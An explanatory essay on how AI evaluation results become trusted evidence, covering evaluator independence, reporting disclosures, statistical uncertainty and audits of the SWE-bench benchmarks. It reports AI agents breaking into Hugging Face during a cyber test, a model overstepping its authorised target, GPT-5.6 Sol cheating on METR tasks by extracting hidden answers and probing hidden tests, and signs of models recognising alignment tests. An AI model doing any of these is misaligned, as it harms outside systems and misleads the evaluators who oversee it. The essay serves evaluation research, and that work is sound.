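# Which AI evaluation results count as shared evidence, and who is recognised to produce them

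## What makes an evaluation result shared evidence

An AI evaluation is a structured test of what an AI model can do, what it tends to do, or what its safeguards keep it from doing. *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (NPR, September 2026) describes the usual form, in which the evaluator gives the system a series of questions or scenarios and analyses the responses. Developers use the results to decide whether a model is ready for release and which requests it should refuse. Governments use them to judge threats to national security, and outside researchers use them to check developers' claims. Only some of these results are accepted by people who otherwise disagree, such as a developer and its critics, and their acceptance depends only partly on the quality of the test.

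### From a test to a headline

In a "Capture the Flag" task, the evaluator hides a piece of text (the flag) in a target computer system, and an AI agent has to find it. An agent is a model that acts through software instead of only answering questions. In *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, the UK government's AI Security Institute described using these tasks extensively. Suppose an evaluator has fifty of them and wants to know whether a new model could help a beginner break into company networks. The figures that follow are invented.

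The evaluator must first establish which *model* it is testing. A developer may have a release version, trained to refuse many hacking requests, and a "helpful-only" version without that training. The AI Security Institute wants access to both, because a refusal is mainly evidence about the safeguards and shows little about the model's underlying skill. The *tasks* are stand-ins for real attacks, because letting the model attack a real company would be irresponsible. The *harness* is the software around the model, including a command line, some memory, the standing prompts and a limit on time or spending. *Elicitation* means trying to get the model's best performance by rewording prompts, changing settings, adding tools or training the model further. A careful evaluator does this on separate practice tasks, because tuning on the fifty test tasks would inflate the score.

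*Scoring* is the easy part here. The agent either produced the flag or it didn't. (Open-ended answers are much harder to score. They need a human expert, or a second model that grades from a written marking scheme, and then someone has to compare the second model's grades with an expert's.)

Suppose the agent finds 30 of 50 flags, a score of 60%. Even if the 50 tasks are a fair sample of the skill being tested, the 95% margin of error is about 14 percentage points either way. The score also depends on the evaluator's choices, such as how many tries the agent gets at each task. If the agent has a 30% chance of solving a task on each independent try, its chance of solving it at least once in five tries is 1 − 0.7⁵, or about 83%. Two honest evaluators with different rules on retries could therefore publish very different scores for the same model.

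The next step is *interpretation*. The evaluator gives the same tasks to security trainees, who find 28 flags, and writes that the model performs at about trainee level on these tasks, with these tools. The developer summarises this as "trainee-level cyber capability", and a newspaper reports that AI can now hack like a professional. Each restatement drops a condition. The conditions matter because such exercises may test only puzzle-solving rather than real offensive ability, and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, lists checking this among an outside reviewer's jobs. The AI Security Institute found that performance can vary greatly between areas of cybersecurity, so a low score in one area does not show that the model is weak in the others. It also warns against making strong claims from automated tests alone.

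### Who runs the tests

Developers know their own models best and run tests on them. Governments also evaluate models, through bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and can draw on security information that nobody else holds. Specialist research organisations, many of them nonprofits, test for particular dangers. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) studies what models can do on their own and how well developers control them, and Apollo Research looks for models that covertly work against their developers' intentions. Benchmark keepers such as Epoch AI and ARC Prize maintain standard sets of problems and publish scores for many models. Commercial firms, including the consultancy Accenture, have also started evaluating models, and university groups such as Stanford's build and criticise tests.

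Andrew Freedman, who heads Fathom, a nonprofit that campaigns for independent verification, told NPR that the field consists of only a few dozen organisations worldwide. Robin Bloomfield, a founder of the safety consultancy Adelard, added that people with the right expertise will probably have come into contact with the AI companies during their careers.

People in AI usually call any evaluator other than the developer a "third party". ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), the international standard vocabulary for testing and certification, uses a stricter definition. It requires a third party to be independent of the product's provider and to have no interest in the product as a user. An outside consultant who works on the provider's behalf and under its control still counts as first-party. Some AI testing described as third-party would not meet this definition. For example, the Frontier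 Model Forum's use of "third-party assessment" includes outsiders adding expertise or extra staff to a developer's internal work, which ISO/IEC would classify as first-party if the developer controls what they do.

### Accepted, true, and agreed

A result is *shared evidence* when parties with different interests accept it as a premise, even if they draw different conclusions from it. The clearest recent case is an incident during a test rather than a score. METR reported in August 2026 that agents in an OpenAI cybersecurity evaluation had broken into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, the month before. OpenAI acknowledges the breach. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) concludes from it that outside testers must work inside the laboratories, because a test of the finished model could not have caught a problem that arose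 much earlier in development. California's attorney general cited the breach in a lawsuit against OpenAI as one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. OpenAI later signed agreements with four outside assessors. These parties agree on very little about policy, but none of them has to establish that the break-in happened before arguing about what follows from it.

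People can accept a result as shared evidence even when it is wrong. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) describes how, before 2008, investors relied on top credit ratings for securities built on risky mortgages, although the ratings did not reflect the risk.

Conversely, a developer's test of its own model may be careful and correct yet persuade no critics. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (2026) praises some companies' published self-evaluations for their method and openness, but holds that no company can credibly evaluate its own product. That is a little too strong, because people tend to believe a developer that reports something damaging about itself, as they did when OpenAI reported what its agents had done. A developer's reassuring results do need outside support.

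Often the parties agree only on the more basic claims. In the invented example, the developer and its critic might both accept "30 flags out of 50 with this harness" but dispute whether that amounts to "trainee level", or accept that too but dispute whether it is dangerous. So saying that an evaluation is "widely accepted" means little unless readers know which statement people have accepted.

### Inspection and recognition

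Someone with no reason to give a result the benefit of the doubt may still accept it, either through inspection, because people other than its producer can check it, or through recognition, because they rely on the producer's standing instead of checking.

The Frontier Model Forum distinguishes between rerunning a test, reviewing its design, and following the reasoning from its results to the safety claim. These checks catch different faults. A rerun can expose a bug in the scoring code or show that the score drops sharply when someone rewords a prompt, but it will repeat any flaw in the test's design. A design review can reveal that capture-the-flag tasks measure puzzle-solving, but it will miss the bug in the scoring code.

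Most readers cannot rerun an evaluation. Doing so may take a near-identical version of the model, the exact prompts and the scoring rules, plus time and computing power, and the same model can behave differently from one run to the next. The Frontier Model Forum adds that full reproduction may be infeasible where it would expose sensitive techniques or company secrets. The Forum may have an interest in saying so, since it represents the companies that hold those secrets, but evaluators keep secrets too. The AI Security Institute wants guarantees that developers will not log its tests, and wants people to be able to trust its results "without revealing our full testing methodology". Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) makes the case for relying on recognised evaluators. It says the company cannot publish everything relevant to its safety work, because some of it would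 help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive, so it shows the material to outside evaluators and has them report evidence and reasoned conclusions.

Even if nothing about an evaluation were secret, few parties could use the information. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* points out that regulators can order an evaluation but rarely have the specialist knowledge to design its criteria. A lack of money and computing hardware is a further barrier, and it can remain even for people credited on the report. In *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) examined a 2025 exercise in which several countries' AI safety institutes tested agents together. Kenyan researchers wrote new tasks on fraud and phishing, translated and annotated test data in Kiswahili, and were credited as co-authors. Singapore and the UK led the testing, and Adan and colleagues found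 no record of Kenya running a model, though they note that this does not settle whether Kenya could have repeated the work alone. A long list of participants is therefore weak evidence that many parties could check the result.

Access does not remove the need for trust, because readers must still trust the investigators, who may in turn have to trust their tools. Mother Jones, in *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), reports that the outside researchers who investigated the Hugging Face break-in had so much material that they handed much of the analysis to AI agents, which they rated well below human researchers in judgement and reliability.

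In practice the two routes mix. A reader can follow the argument of a published risk assessment and still have to trust the assessor about the logs behind it. *ABC's of Conformity Assessment* (Carnahan and Phelps, 2018), a primer from the US standards agency NIST, says such trust depends on the assessor's impartiality, consistency and competence, the kinds of checks it makes, and the adequacy of the standard it applies. On the last of these, Kalkar and colleagues point out that proving an evaluator can apply a method properly does not establish that the method supports the intended claim. For example, a laboratory could accurately count the flags a model captures without learning how the model would perform against a real network.

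### Five words that public debate runs together

Much confusion about who may vouch for a model comes from treating the following words as interchangeable.

| Word | What it means for an evaluator | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | The developer does not control its methods, conclusions or reporting | No fixed authority; the evaluator claims it and others judge |
| Recognised | Others rely on its results without checking them | Whoever relies on it, or sometimes an official body |
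| Accredited | It has shown that it is competent for a stated kind of work | An accreditation body |
| Designated | It may perform a function that a law names | A government |
| Registered | It appears on an official list and has met the conditions for listing | The keeper of the list |

"Independent" is the most troublesome term because some people define it more strictly than others. ISO/IEC define it as freedom from another party's control or authority, and treat impartiality (objectivity about the outcome) separately. An evaluator can be free of a company's control and still strongly want it to succeed or fail. Adan and colleagues require more than ISO/IEC do. The evaluator must also be free of undue influence from whoever supplies its computers and model access, be able to run and repeat its tests, and be able to keep operating over time.

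METR has informal recognition, since Anthropic and OpenAI both turn to it and the press quotes its findings, but its independence is disputed. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that under the rules for financial auditors METR would probably have to step aside, and cites METR's own disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. NPR reported that METR has also told readers that its access to unreleased models and free computing power gives it a reason to stay on cordial terms with the companies, though it takes no other payment from them and keeps autonomy over its methods. Both accounts can be right, since Gyges applies an auditor's test and METR describes who controls the research.

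"Accredited" has a technical meaning that does not really apply to AI evaluators yet. ISO/IEC defines accreditation as a third party's formal statement that a testing body has demonstrated competence, impartiality and consistent operation in specific activities. Kalkar and colleagues wrote in November 2026 that neither the criteria nor the institutions to accredit AI evaluators exist. The corresponding statement about a product is called certification. Before it took its present name in February 2025, the AI Security Institute wrote that the science was too immature to certify any model as safe.

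Governments have begun to recognise AI auditors without waiting for accreditation. California's SB 813, which became law on 9 September 2026 according to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), provides for "independent verification organisations". A California Assembly committee analysis, written before the final amendments, defines such an organisation as an AI auditor that a state agency has designated for its demonstrated expertise. CIO Dive reported that a companion measure, AB 1405, creates a state registry of AI auditors with standards for independence, transparency and integrity. An auditor could therefore be registered without being designated, and designated without being accredited.

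In older fields, "recognised" can have an official meaning. An archived NIST page from 2004 describes a programme that granted "recognition" to accreditors, the bodies that vet testing laboratories, after an on-site assessment, which was repeated every two years. When a newspaper calls an AI evaluator "recognised", the word doesn't refer to any comparable process.

### Why it became urgent in 2026

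The Hugging Face break-in was one of several that year in which AI agents entered systems without authorization. Kalkar and colleagues also list intrusions into government data and leaks of user information. The companies responded by promising outside scrutiny. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed to giving embedded evaluators, who are outsiders working inside the developer, nearly the same access as employees. OpenAI's Sam Altman made the same pledge. At the end of that month, six technology companies signed a White House document that included a promise to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator".

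So the companies under suspicion had promised that outsiders would vouch for them, when no institution could say which outsiders were fit to do so. METR staff started work inside Anthropic in October, and OpenAI named its four assessors (Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce) on 16 November, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Mother Jones objected that OpenAI kept the final say over much of what the assessors could examine. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, called the assessors credible, but he too found that they had less access than Altman had pledged.

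## What a report must disclose so that others can check it

Outsiders usually have only the written report to inspect. When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, some of the scores in the launch post changed within hours. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra’s evaluation metrics*, compared archived copies and found that Astra's hallucination rate, which measures how often a model makes things up, fell from 4.2% to 2% and later returned to 4.2%. Not every change favoured Astra. An OpenAI spokesperson described the changes as fixes and added that most evaluations vary by a few percentage points with "the exact checkpoint, scaffold, and evaluation run". (A checkpoint is a saved version of a model, and a scaffold is a harness.) That is a fair defence, but readers can apply it only if the report states which checkpoint, scaffold and run produced the scores.

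### The model and the tasks

If a report omits the exact *model version*, readers may credit the model on sale with another model's score. OpenAI raised the score of GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra's predecessor, on a cybersecurity test from 5.5% to 11.5%. It then told Forlini that it might go back to 5.5%, because the higher figure came from a level of reasoning effort that customers cannot buy. *Best Practice*, a July 2026 guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government institutes, says that different hosting companies can serve the same model with materially different capabilities. One may, for instance, store the model's numbers at lower precision. The guide therefore recommends recording the provider too.

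If the report doesn't state whether *safeguards* were on, readers may mistake refusals for inability, or mistake an unprotected model's score for what an ordinary user could get. OpenAI's launch page for Astra reports that in a test modelled on the Hugging Face break-in, Sol "without production safeguards" went beyond its authorised target 48% of the time and Astra 0%. That sentence states the condition only for Sol. To credit the improvement to Astra's training, a reader has to know that Astra also ran without safeguards.

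For the *task set*, readers need to know what kind of tasks it contains and how many, partly so that they can look for faulty or leaked ones. Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy of Stanford told Forlini that Astra's system card, the technical document that accompanies a release, didn't give the number of items in the hallucination test. Without that number, readers can't tell whether the drop from 4.2% to 2% is meaningful. The difference would be about four answers on a 200-question test, which could easily be chance, but 110 answers on a 5,000-question test, which chance couldn't plausibly explain.

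### One model, two scores on ARC-AGI-3

If a report doesn't describe the *harness*, the software surrounding the model, readers may credit the model with what the harness did or blame it for what the harness prevented. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of turn-based puzzle games that a model plays without instructions, so it has to work out the rules and the goal. On the day GPT-6 Astra launched, ARC Prize, which maintains the benchmark, published two scores for the model, 62.7% and 99.9%, in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

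The 62.7% came from the Standard harness, which gives every company's models the same minimal interface and carries forward only the notes they save. The 99.9% came from the Provider Adapter harness, which uses features that OpenAI designed for its own models. This harness preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long histories so that they fit (compaction). Reasoning effort also differed, with the 62.7% run at maximum and the 99.9% at high.

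| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

At equal effort the harnesses are 36 points apart at maximum and 45 at high, so effort does not explain the gap.

Astra's 62.7% can be compared with Sol's 7.8% because both models used the same interface, and the comparison shows a very large advance. The 99.9% is evidence of what Astra can do in these games when a developer switches on OpenAI's context features. Press coverage widely compared that 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, which mixes the two harnesses and inflates the advance. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* admits that the outlet's own launch story made this comparison.

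No Sol result is exactly comparable to the 99.9%. The closest is in OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), published five weeks before Astra's launch, which reports that retained reasoning and compaction raised Sol's score from 13.3% to 38.3%. However, OpenAI ran that experiment on the public games, whereas Astra's scores come from a set that ARC Prize does not release.

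OpenAI complained that the official harness discarded Sol's reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters, so the model kept having to work out the game afresh. It recommended that evaluators use the settings in its own products. ARC Prize replied that a shared interface allows a fair comparison across companies, and that a truly general AI should be able to cope with it. OpenAI gains from its own recommendation, but it has a point, because a score from a harness that discards a model's reasoning is a poor guide to what customers will get. But a buyer choosing between two companies' models learns little if each company uses its own harness. ARC Prize now publishes both scores with labels, which takes little effort and is useful to both kinds of reader.

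A reader also needs to know the *scoring rule* to interpret the 62.7%. The score compares a player's efficiency, measured in number of actions, with a human baseline. A reader who took it for the share of games solved would think 62.7% was well below human level, because ARC Prize reports that humans can solve every game. But OpenAI estimated from the official logs that the average human tester scored 48% on the public games.

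### Budget and number of runs

A report must disclose the *budget*, because without it a reader may mistake a score for the most the model can do. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) cites a UK AISI cyber test in which raising the limit from 10 million to 100 million tokens (pieces of text a model reads and writes) improved performance by up to 59%. Performance was still rising at the higher limit, so the result was only a lower bound. OpenAI also suggests reporting the expected cost of each success, because a low success rate can still be worrying when attempts are cheap. A model that succeeds 5% of the time at $20 an attempt costs about $400 per success, which a criminal gang could afford.

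Published costs also let readers check whether an evaluator followed its own rules. Astra's two headline runs on ARC-AGI-3 cost about $26,000 and $19,000, yet ARC Prize's testing policy, as of November 2026, caps any run at $10,000.

The *number of runs* matters because a single run may be lucky. ARC Prize's policy is to use one run. In the table, Astra scored twice as high on the Standard harness with no reasoning effort as with low effort. The difference could be a real quirk of the model or chance, and one run at each setting isn't enough to tell which.

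If an evaluator makes several runs and publishes only the best, the score will be too high on average. For example, if a model's score varies from run to run with a standard deviation of two points, the best of five runs will average about 2.3 points above the model's true mean. Reuel and Hardy see a risk of this "benchmaxxing" in launch-day revisions. In one revision, Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3 rose from 98.6% in the draft OpenAI sent to journalists, which matches the Provider Adapter score at maximum effort, to 99.99% in the live post, which is close to the score at high effort. OpenAI does disclose that its launch scores are "the maximum at any effort", which may explain this change.

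Vincent Sunn Chen of Snorkel AI told Forlini that late changes are normal, but companies should report what changed when they revise a number. Preregistration is a stricter remedy, which the Network considers best practice. Evaluators decide which experiments to run and draft the report before they start work on the model.

### Three time horizons from one set of runs

How a report treats cheating can matter even more than the harness. METR (2026) set out to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's "50% time horizon", which is how long a human takes on tasks that the model completes half the time. METR fits a curve to the model's successes and failures on software tasks of different lengths and finds where the predicted success rate drops to 50%. For a strong model, that point depends heavily on a few very long tasks.

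METR detected cheating by Sol more often than by any other public model it had tested on the same harness. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using a strategy the task forbids. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that set out the expected answer. In another, it planted code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the hidden tests. METR published the estimate under three different rules.

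| How METR counted the cheating runs | Estimate | 95% interval | What the figure can support |
|---|---|---|---|
| As failures (its standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | The length of task that Sol completes by permitted means half the time |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | Very little, because several informative long tasks have no data left |
| As successes | Over 270 hours | Not given | The length of task on which Sol gets the scorer to accept its work, by fair means or foul |

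Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* says that 11.3 hours is roughly level with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and that 270 hours is nearly seven working weeks. A report that gave only one of these numbers, without the rule used to calculate it, would let a critic call the model ordinary or an enthusiast call it revolutionary based on the same runs.

The 11.3-hour figure is the most useful one for an employer who wants honest work. It may understate what Sol can do, since a model that takes a shortcut might also have been able to do the task properly. It may also be too high, because METR can only mark down cheating it detects. The figure above 270 hours gives some indication of Sol's skill at finding exploits, which matters for cybersecurity, but it is far outside the range in which METR trusts its tasks. Excluding the runs in which Sol cheated skews the result,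 because the remaining runs are not a random sample.

METR considers none of the three robust. It still concluded that Sol was not significantly beyond other leading models, but it relied largely on the long-term trend and other scores that OpenAI had shared, rather than on its own measurement. A similar problem had arisen with the earlier GPT-5.4. According to OpenAI, METR's estimate for that model fell from about 13 hours to about 6 after human reviewers removed the successes that came from exploiting the test.

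Readers also need to know of any *signs that the model recognised the test*, because otherwise they may assume that it behaves the same way in use. OpenAI's playbook describes an experiment in which Apollo Research led GPT-5.5 to understand that high scores might block its deployment or cause its developers to remove some of its knowledge. The model answered correctly anyway, which suggests that it wasn't underperforming on purpose. But its written reasoning showed moderate or stronger signs that it suspected a test of its alignment in 52% of these samples and in none of the comparison samples, so the result is less reassuring than the score alone would suggest. Finding no such signs would not have ruled out recognition, since the Network points out that a model may recognise a test without saying so.

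### The margin of error

Two models that score 60% and 64% may be equally good, and a report that omits *uncertainty* hides this. If a model passes a proportion *p* of *n* tasks, the standard error of its pass rate is

√(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*).

The standard error measures how far the observed success rate typically falls from the rate the model would achieve over a very large number of similar tasks. For a 60% success rate on 100 tasks, it is √(0.6 × 0.4 / 100) = √0.0024, or about 4.9 percentage points. A 95% interval extends roughly twice as far in each direction, from about 50% to 70%. Because the number of tasks is under the square root, halving the standard error takes four times as many tasks.

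The Canadian AI Safety Institute's *What information should AI evaluators share?* gives a similar example, in which a score of 83 out of 100 has a 95% interval from 74% to 89%. If a second model scores 87, the intervals overlap, and the institute concludes that there may be no statistical reason to think it better. When both models answer the same questions, comparing their answers question by question is a more sensitive test than checking for overlap, but it wouldn't change the conclusion here. Even if the second model solved everything the first one did and four questions more, two equally good models would produce a split that lopsided one time in eight.

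The formula is unreliable for rates close to 0% or 100%. For a rate of 0%, like Astra's in the test of staying within an authorised target, it gives an error of zero. That is wrong, because even if a model misbehaves in none of 100 cases, the data are still compatible with a true rate of about 3%.

Its larger weakness is that it assumes the tasks are independent. Suppose the 100 tasks are 20 groups of five, each group built on one piece of software, and a model solves either all five tasks in a group or none. Then there are only 20 independent results, and the standard error for a 60% score is 11 points, not 4.9. Running the same 100 tasks ten times doesn't produce 1,000 independent results either. NIST's *New Report* warns that common ways of analysing benchmarks can rest on unstated assumptions of this sort and misjudge the uncertainty. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical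 Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026) proposes statistical models that estimate the difficulty of each task and separate the sources of variation.

A statistical model cannot correct for poor elicitation or a bad choice of tasks. The 36-point gap between Astra's scores at maximum effort is far larger than any plausible sampling error, and more games would not have closed it. Careful elicitation also increases the sampling error, because it leaves fewer tasks to score. As a rule of thumb, the Network recommends that evaluators tune prompts and settings on 70–80% of their tasks and report results only on the rest, though it says those with large task sets can tune on a smaller share. With 100 tasks, the rule leaves about 25 for the final score, which doubles the standard error to 9.8 points.

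### Two guides to reporting

OpenAI published its playbook on 29 May 2026 as advice to outside evaluators who test models like its own. The Network's guide appeared in July. The Network's ten members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the UK and the US. The guide is its first on best practice, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). It builds on a US government draft from January that NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* introduced for public comment.

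The developer and the governments both want evaluators to state what the test is for, describe the exact system and its settings, record how they elicited its performance, and look for cheating and for signs that the model recognised the test. They also agree that the right set-up depends on the claim. Comparing models requires fixed conditions, whereas a test of what a model can do at its best should be adapted to that model.

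The two guides differ most on statistics and scope. The Network asks for standard errors or confidence intervals, several trials of each task and full logs. OpenAI's closing list of what reports should contain covers the budget and the number of attempts in detail but has no item for statistical uncertainty. The Network leaves out tests of safeguards, the interpretation of results, and tests of agents, although it notes that many of its practices carry over to agents. ARC-AGI-3 and METR's time horizon, the two results that most need explaining, are both tests of agents, so the more detailed guide to reporting them comes from OpenAI, whose models they measure.

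OpenAI's advice on harnesses tends to raise its models' scores. But in a test of dangerous skills, a higher score makes a model look riskier, so higher scores aren't always in the company's interest. Each side also recommends its own software. OpenAI asks evaluators testing its models' capabilities to run at least a baseline in Codex, its coding agent, and the Network suggests tools including the UK institute's Inspect.

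The guides were not written independently, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would otherwise be. OpenAI takes its examples from UK AISI, METR and Apollo Research. The Network draws on METR's protocols and on the US draft, which reflects work with leading American AI organisations.

### Tasks too dangerous to publish

A test of whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon may have to contain detailed questions about building one and the correct answers. A realistic hacking test may contain a working attack. The Canadian AI Safety Institute says that evaluators cannot safely publish such material, and that a full account of how testers got past a model's safeguards would amount to instructions. It also advises keeping some harmless tasks private, because developers may end up training later models on anything public.

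Danger justifies withholding only the tasks themselves and some of the elicitation, such as prompts that defeat a safeguard. Even for the most sensitive test, evaluators can publish the number of runs, the token limit, the rule for handling cheating and the confidence interval, because none of these would help anyone grow a pathogen.

The Canadian institute proposes that evaluators describe how they created and validated the task set and publish data about it, possibly with synthetic examples. For a set of 200 secret questions on laboratory work with viruses, the evaluator could publish the number of questions on each topic, how often independent experts agreed on the answers, what human specialists scored, and a few invented questions of the same form about a harmless organism. A reader could then calculate the standard error, see whether the questions were hard for specialists, and notice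 if most of them covered a single technique. The reader still could not check the marking key for wrong answers or confirm that the invented questions resemble the real ones.

Somebody has to see the questions to check those things. The institute therefore suggests different levels of detail for the public, for trusted bodies such as government institutes, and for developers, who need the specifics to fix weaknesses. A government institute that received the 200 questions could check the answer key and rerun the questions on the same model. The public would have to trust that institute's account of the outcome, but would no longer depend on the original evaluator alone.

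OpenAI's list of what to report has a wider exception, for "any security or confidentiality concerns". Confidentiality can cover commercial secrets, which are not among the Canadian institute's reasons for withholding. A developer could use this exception to withhold details of a harness even if disclosing them would endanger nobody.

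## How benchmarks gain and lose acceptance

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed scoring rule. Once readers know a benchmark, a report can name it instead of describing a new test, and readers can compare the score with dozens of earlier scores. A benchmark usually becomes a common reference in stages. Someone publishes the tasks, developers quote their scores when they launch models, an outside body begins to run the test, and eventually governments and public data sites use the results. A benchmark can pass through all these stages without anyone rechecking most of its tasks.

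### How SWE-bench Verified became a standard

SWE-bench, released in 2023, tests whether a model can fix real software faults. Each task comes from one of 12 open-source projects written in Python. The model gets a written description of the problem and the code as it stood before a human programmer fixed the fault, and has to change the code. The changed code must then pass all of a set of hidden tests. Some of these failed before the human fix and passed after it, and are used to check that the model has solved the problem, while the others passed both before and after, and are used to check that it hasn't broken anything else.

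The original SWE-bench had many bad tasks. Some tests rejected correct fixes, and some descriptions were too vague to act on. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes how the company worked with software engineers in 2024 to review 1,699 tasks, with three engineers reviewing each one. OpenAI kept 500 and published them as SWE-bench Verified.

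Developers soon routinely reported SWE-bench Verified scores when they released models. OpenAI also tracks progress in coding under its Preparedness Framework, its policy for managing severe risks from its models. Epoch AI ran the benchmark independently. It had reviewed the benchmark and was confident that the error rate was relatively low. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* estimates the rate at 5–10%.

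Even when Verified was most widely accepted, the scores in launch tables were not all based on the same tasks. Some tasks would not run reliably on some computers, so developers left them out. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI tested GPT-5 on 477 tasks and Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 3.7 on 489. At worst, if a model passed 75% of 477 tasks and failed the other 23, it would score just under 72% on the full 500. The real effect was probably much smaller, since Epoch AI calculated that dropping its own 16 unreliable tasks would change one model's score by only 0.1 points.

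### The February 2026 audit

By early 2026 progress had slowed, with the best score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures were due to the models or the benchmark. It had at least six engineers review each of 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. The engineers found serious faults in 59.4% of the tasks.

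Most of the faulty tasks had tests that were too strict. One task was to write a tool that reads a certain kind of annotation in Python code. Its tests required a function called "get_annotation", a name that appeared nowhere in the description, so a model that wrote a working solution under any other name failed. Other tests checked for things that weren't in the task description. In one case the human programmer had fixed three bugs at once and the description covered only one, so a model that did exactly what was described failed the tests for the other two.

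The 59.4% figure applies only to the 138 tasks OpenAI audited. It amounts to 82 tasks, or about 16% of the full benchmark of 500. OpenAI chose the 138 because a strong model struggled with them, so overly strict tests are probably rarer among the rest. Still, 16% is well above Epoch AI's estimate, and an audit of failures cannot find tests that are too easy to pass. METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) addresses that problem by having four maintainers, the people who decide which changes go into a project, review fixes that the automatic grader had accepted. They would have rejected many of them.

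OpenAI also checked whether models had seen the test material in training, which is called contamination. It had GPT-5 question three models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, for up to 15 turns about each task. Given only a task's identification number, Google's Gemini 3 Flash reproduced details of the task's description and fix. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a programmer's comment word for word. All three models had clearly seen some of the tasks, though this doesn't show how much of their scores came from memory.

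GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible to solve from the description, which is a better clue to the size of the effect. Those tasks are worth 6.2 points, slightly more than the six-month rise in the best score. OpenAI concluded that gains on Verified no longer reflected meaningful gains in real coding ability, and it stopped reporting the scores. That conclusion is fair for small differences between leading models, but a gap between scores of 30% and 80% would still indicate a meaningful difference in coding ability.

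### The rise and retraction of SWE-bench Pro

OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-bench Pro, which the data company Scale AI had launched the previous September. *SWE-Bench Pro* (2025) described its tasks as harder, more varied and "contamination-resistant". OpenAI's tests supported the claim about contamination, finding fewer and milder cases than in Verified. But OpenAI had not yet given Pro's tasks the kind of audit that had just discredited Verified.

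An objection, *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, appeared the day after the recommendation. On the same page, an individual describes auditing all the benchmark's tasks and finding 15–24% of them unsolvable. That person had reported the problem to the benchmark's maintainers and received no reply.

Meanwhile, outside support was making SWE-Bench Pro look established. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a nonprofit, added it to a public dashboard. CAIS's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* explains that CAIS validated its set-up by reproducing the scores OpenAI had reported for GPT-5.4. This was good evidence that OpenAI had reported its scores accurately, but any faults in the tasks would affect both sets of scores.

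In July 2026 OpenAI published the missing audit. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that the best pass rate on Pro's 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. An automated filter flagged 286 tasks as suspicious. Human engineers reviewed these tasks, and so did AI agents, whose findings went to a researcher for a final judgement.

| | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-bench Pro |
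|---|---|---|
| Date of audit | February 2026 | July 2026 |
| Tasks in the set | 500 | 731 (public part) |
| Tasks reviewed closely | 138 that o3 often failed | 286 that a filter flagged |
| Engineers per task | At least six | Five |
| Tasks found faulty | 82 | 200 (agents and researcher) or 249 (engineers) |
| Share of the whole set | At least 16% | 27% or 34% |

OpenAI settled on an estimate of about 30% and retracted its recommendation.

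The numbers also imply that models were passing tasks they should not have been able to pass. A pass rate of 80.3% means 587 tasks. If 200 tasks are broken, only 531 are sound, so the best model must have passed at least 56 broken ones. The review that found the 200 broken tasks classed about 30 as having tests so lenient that an incomplete fix could pass. Even if the model passed all of those, it also passed at least 26 tasks whose tests were too strict or whose instructions were incomplete or misleading. It may have guessed well, picked up hints from nearby code or remembered the answers.

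According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped Pro from its rankings after finding that some models copied solutions from the projects' recorded histories.

### When a competitor sets the standard

OpenAI created Verified and later retired it, then recommended Pro and withdrew that recommendation. It also competes on these tests, so it could gain by retiring one on which a rival was ahead. But others can check its findings without trusting its motives, because the audited tasks are public and the February report identifies several by number. Other people have also reached similar conclusions. Epoch AI now labels Verified "Flawed", Artificial Analysis abandoned Pro before OpenAI did, and the individual's estimate of 15–24% is lower than OpenAI's but still damning.

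The field's dependence on OpenAI is more worrying. Having five engineers each review 286 tasks means paying for 1,430 reviews, which few organisations outside the large developers would do. Nothing happened when an individual reported much the same problem.

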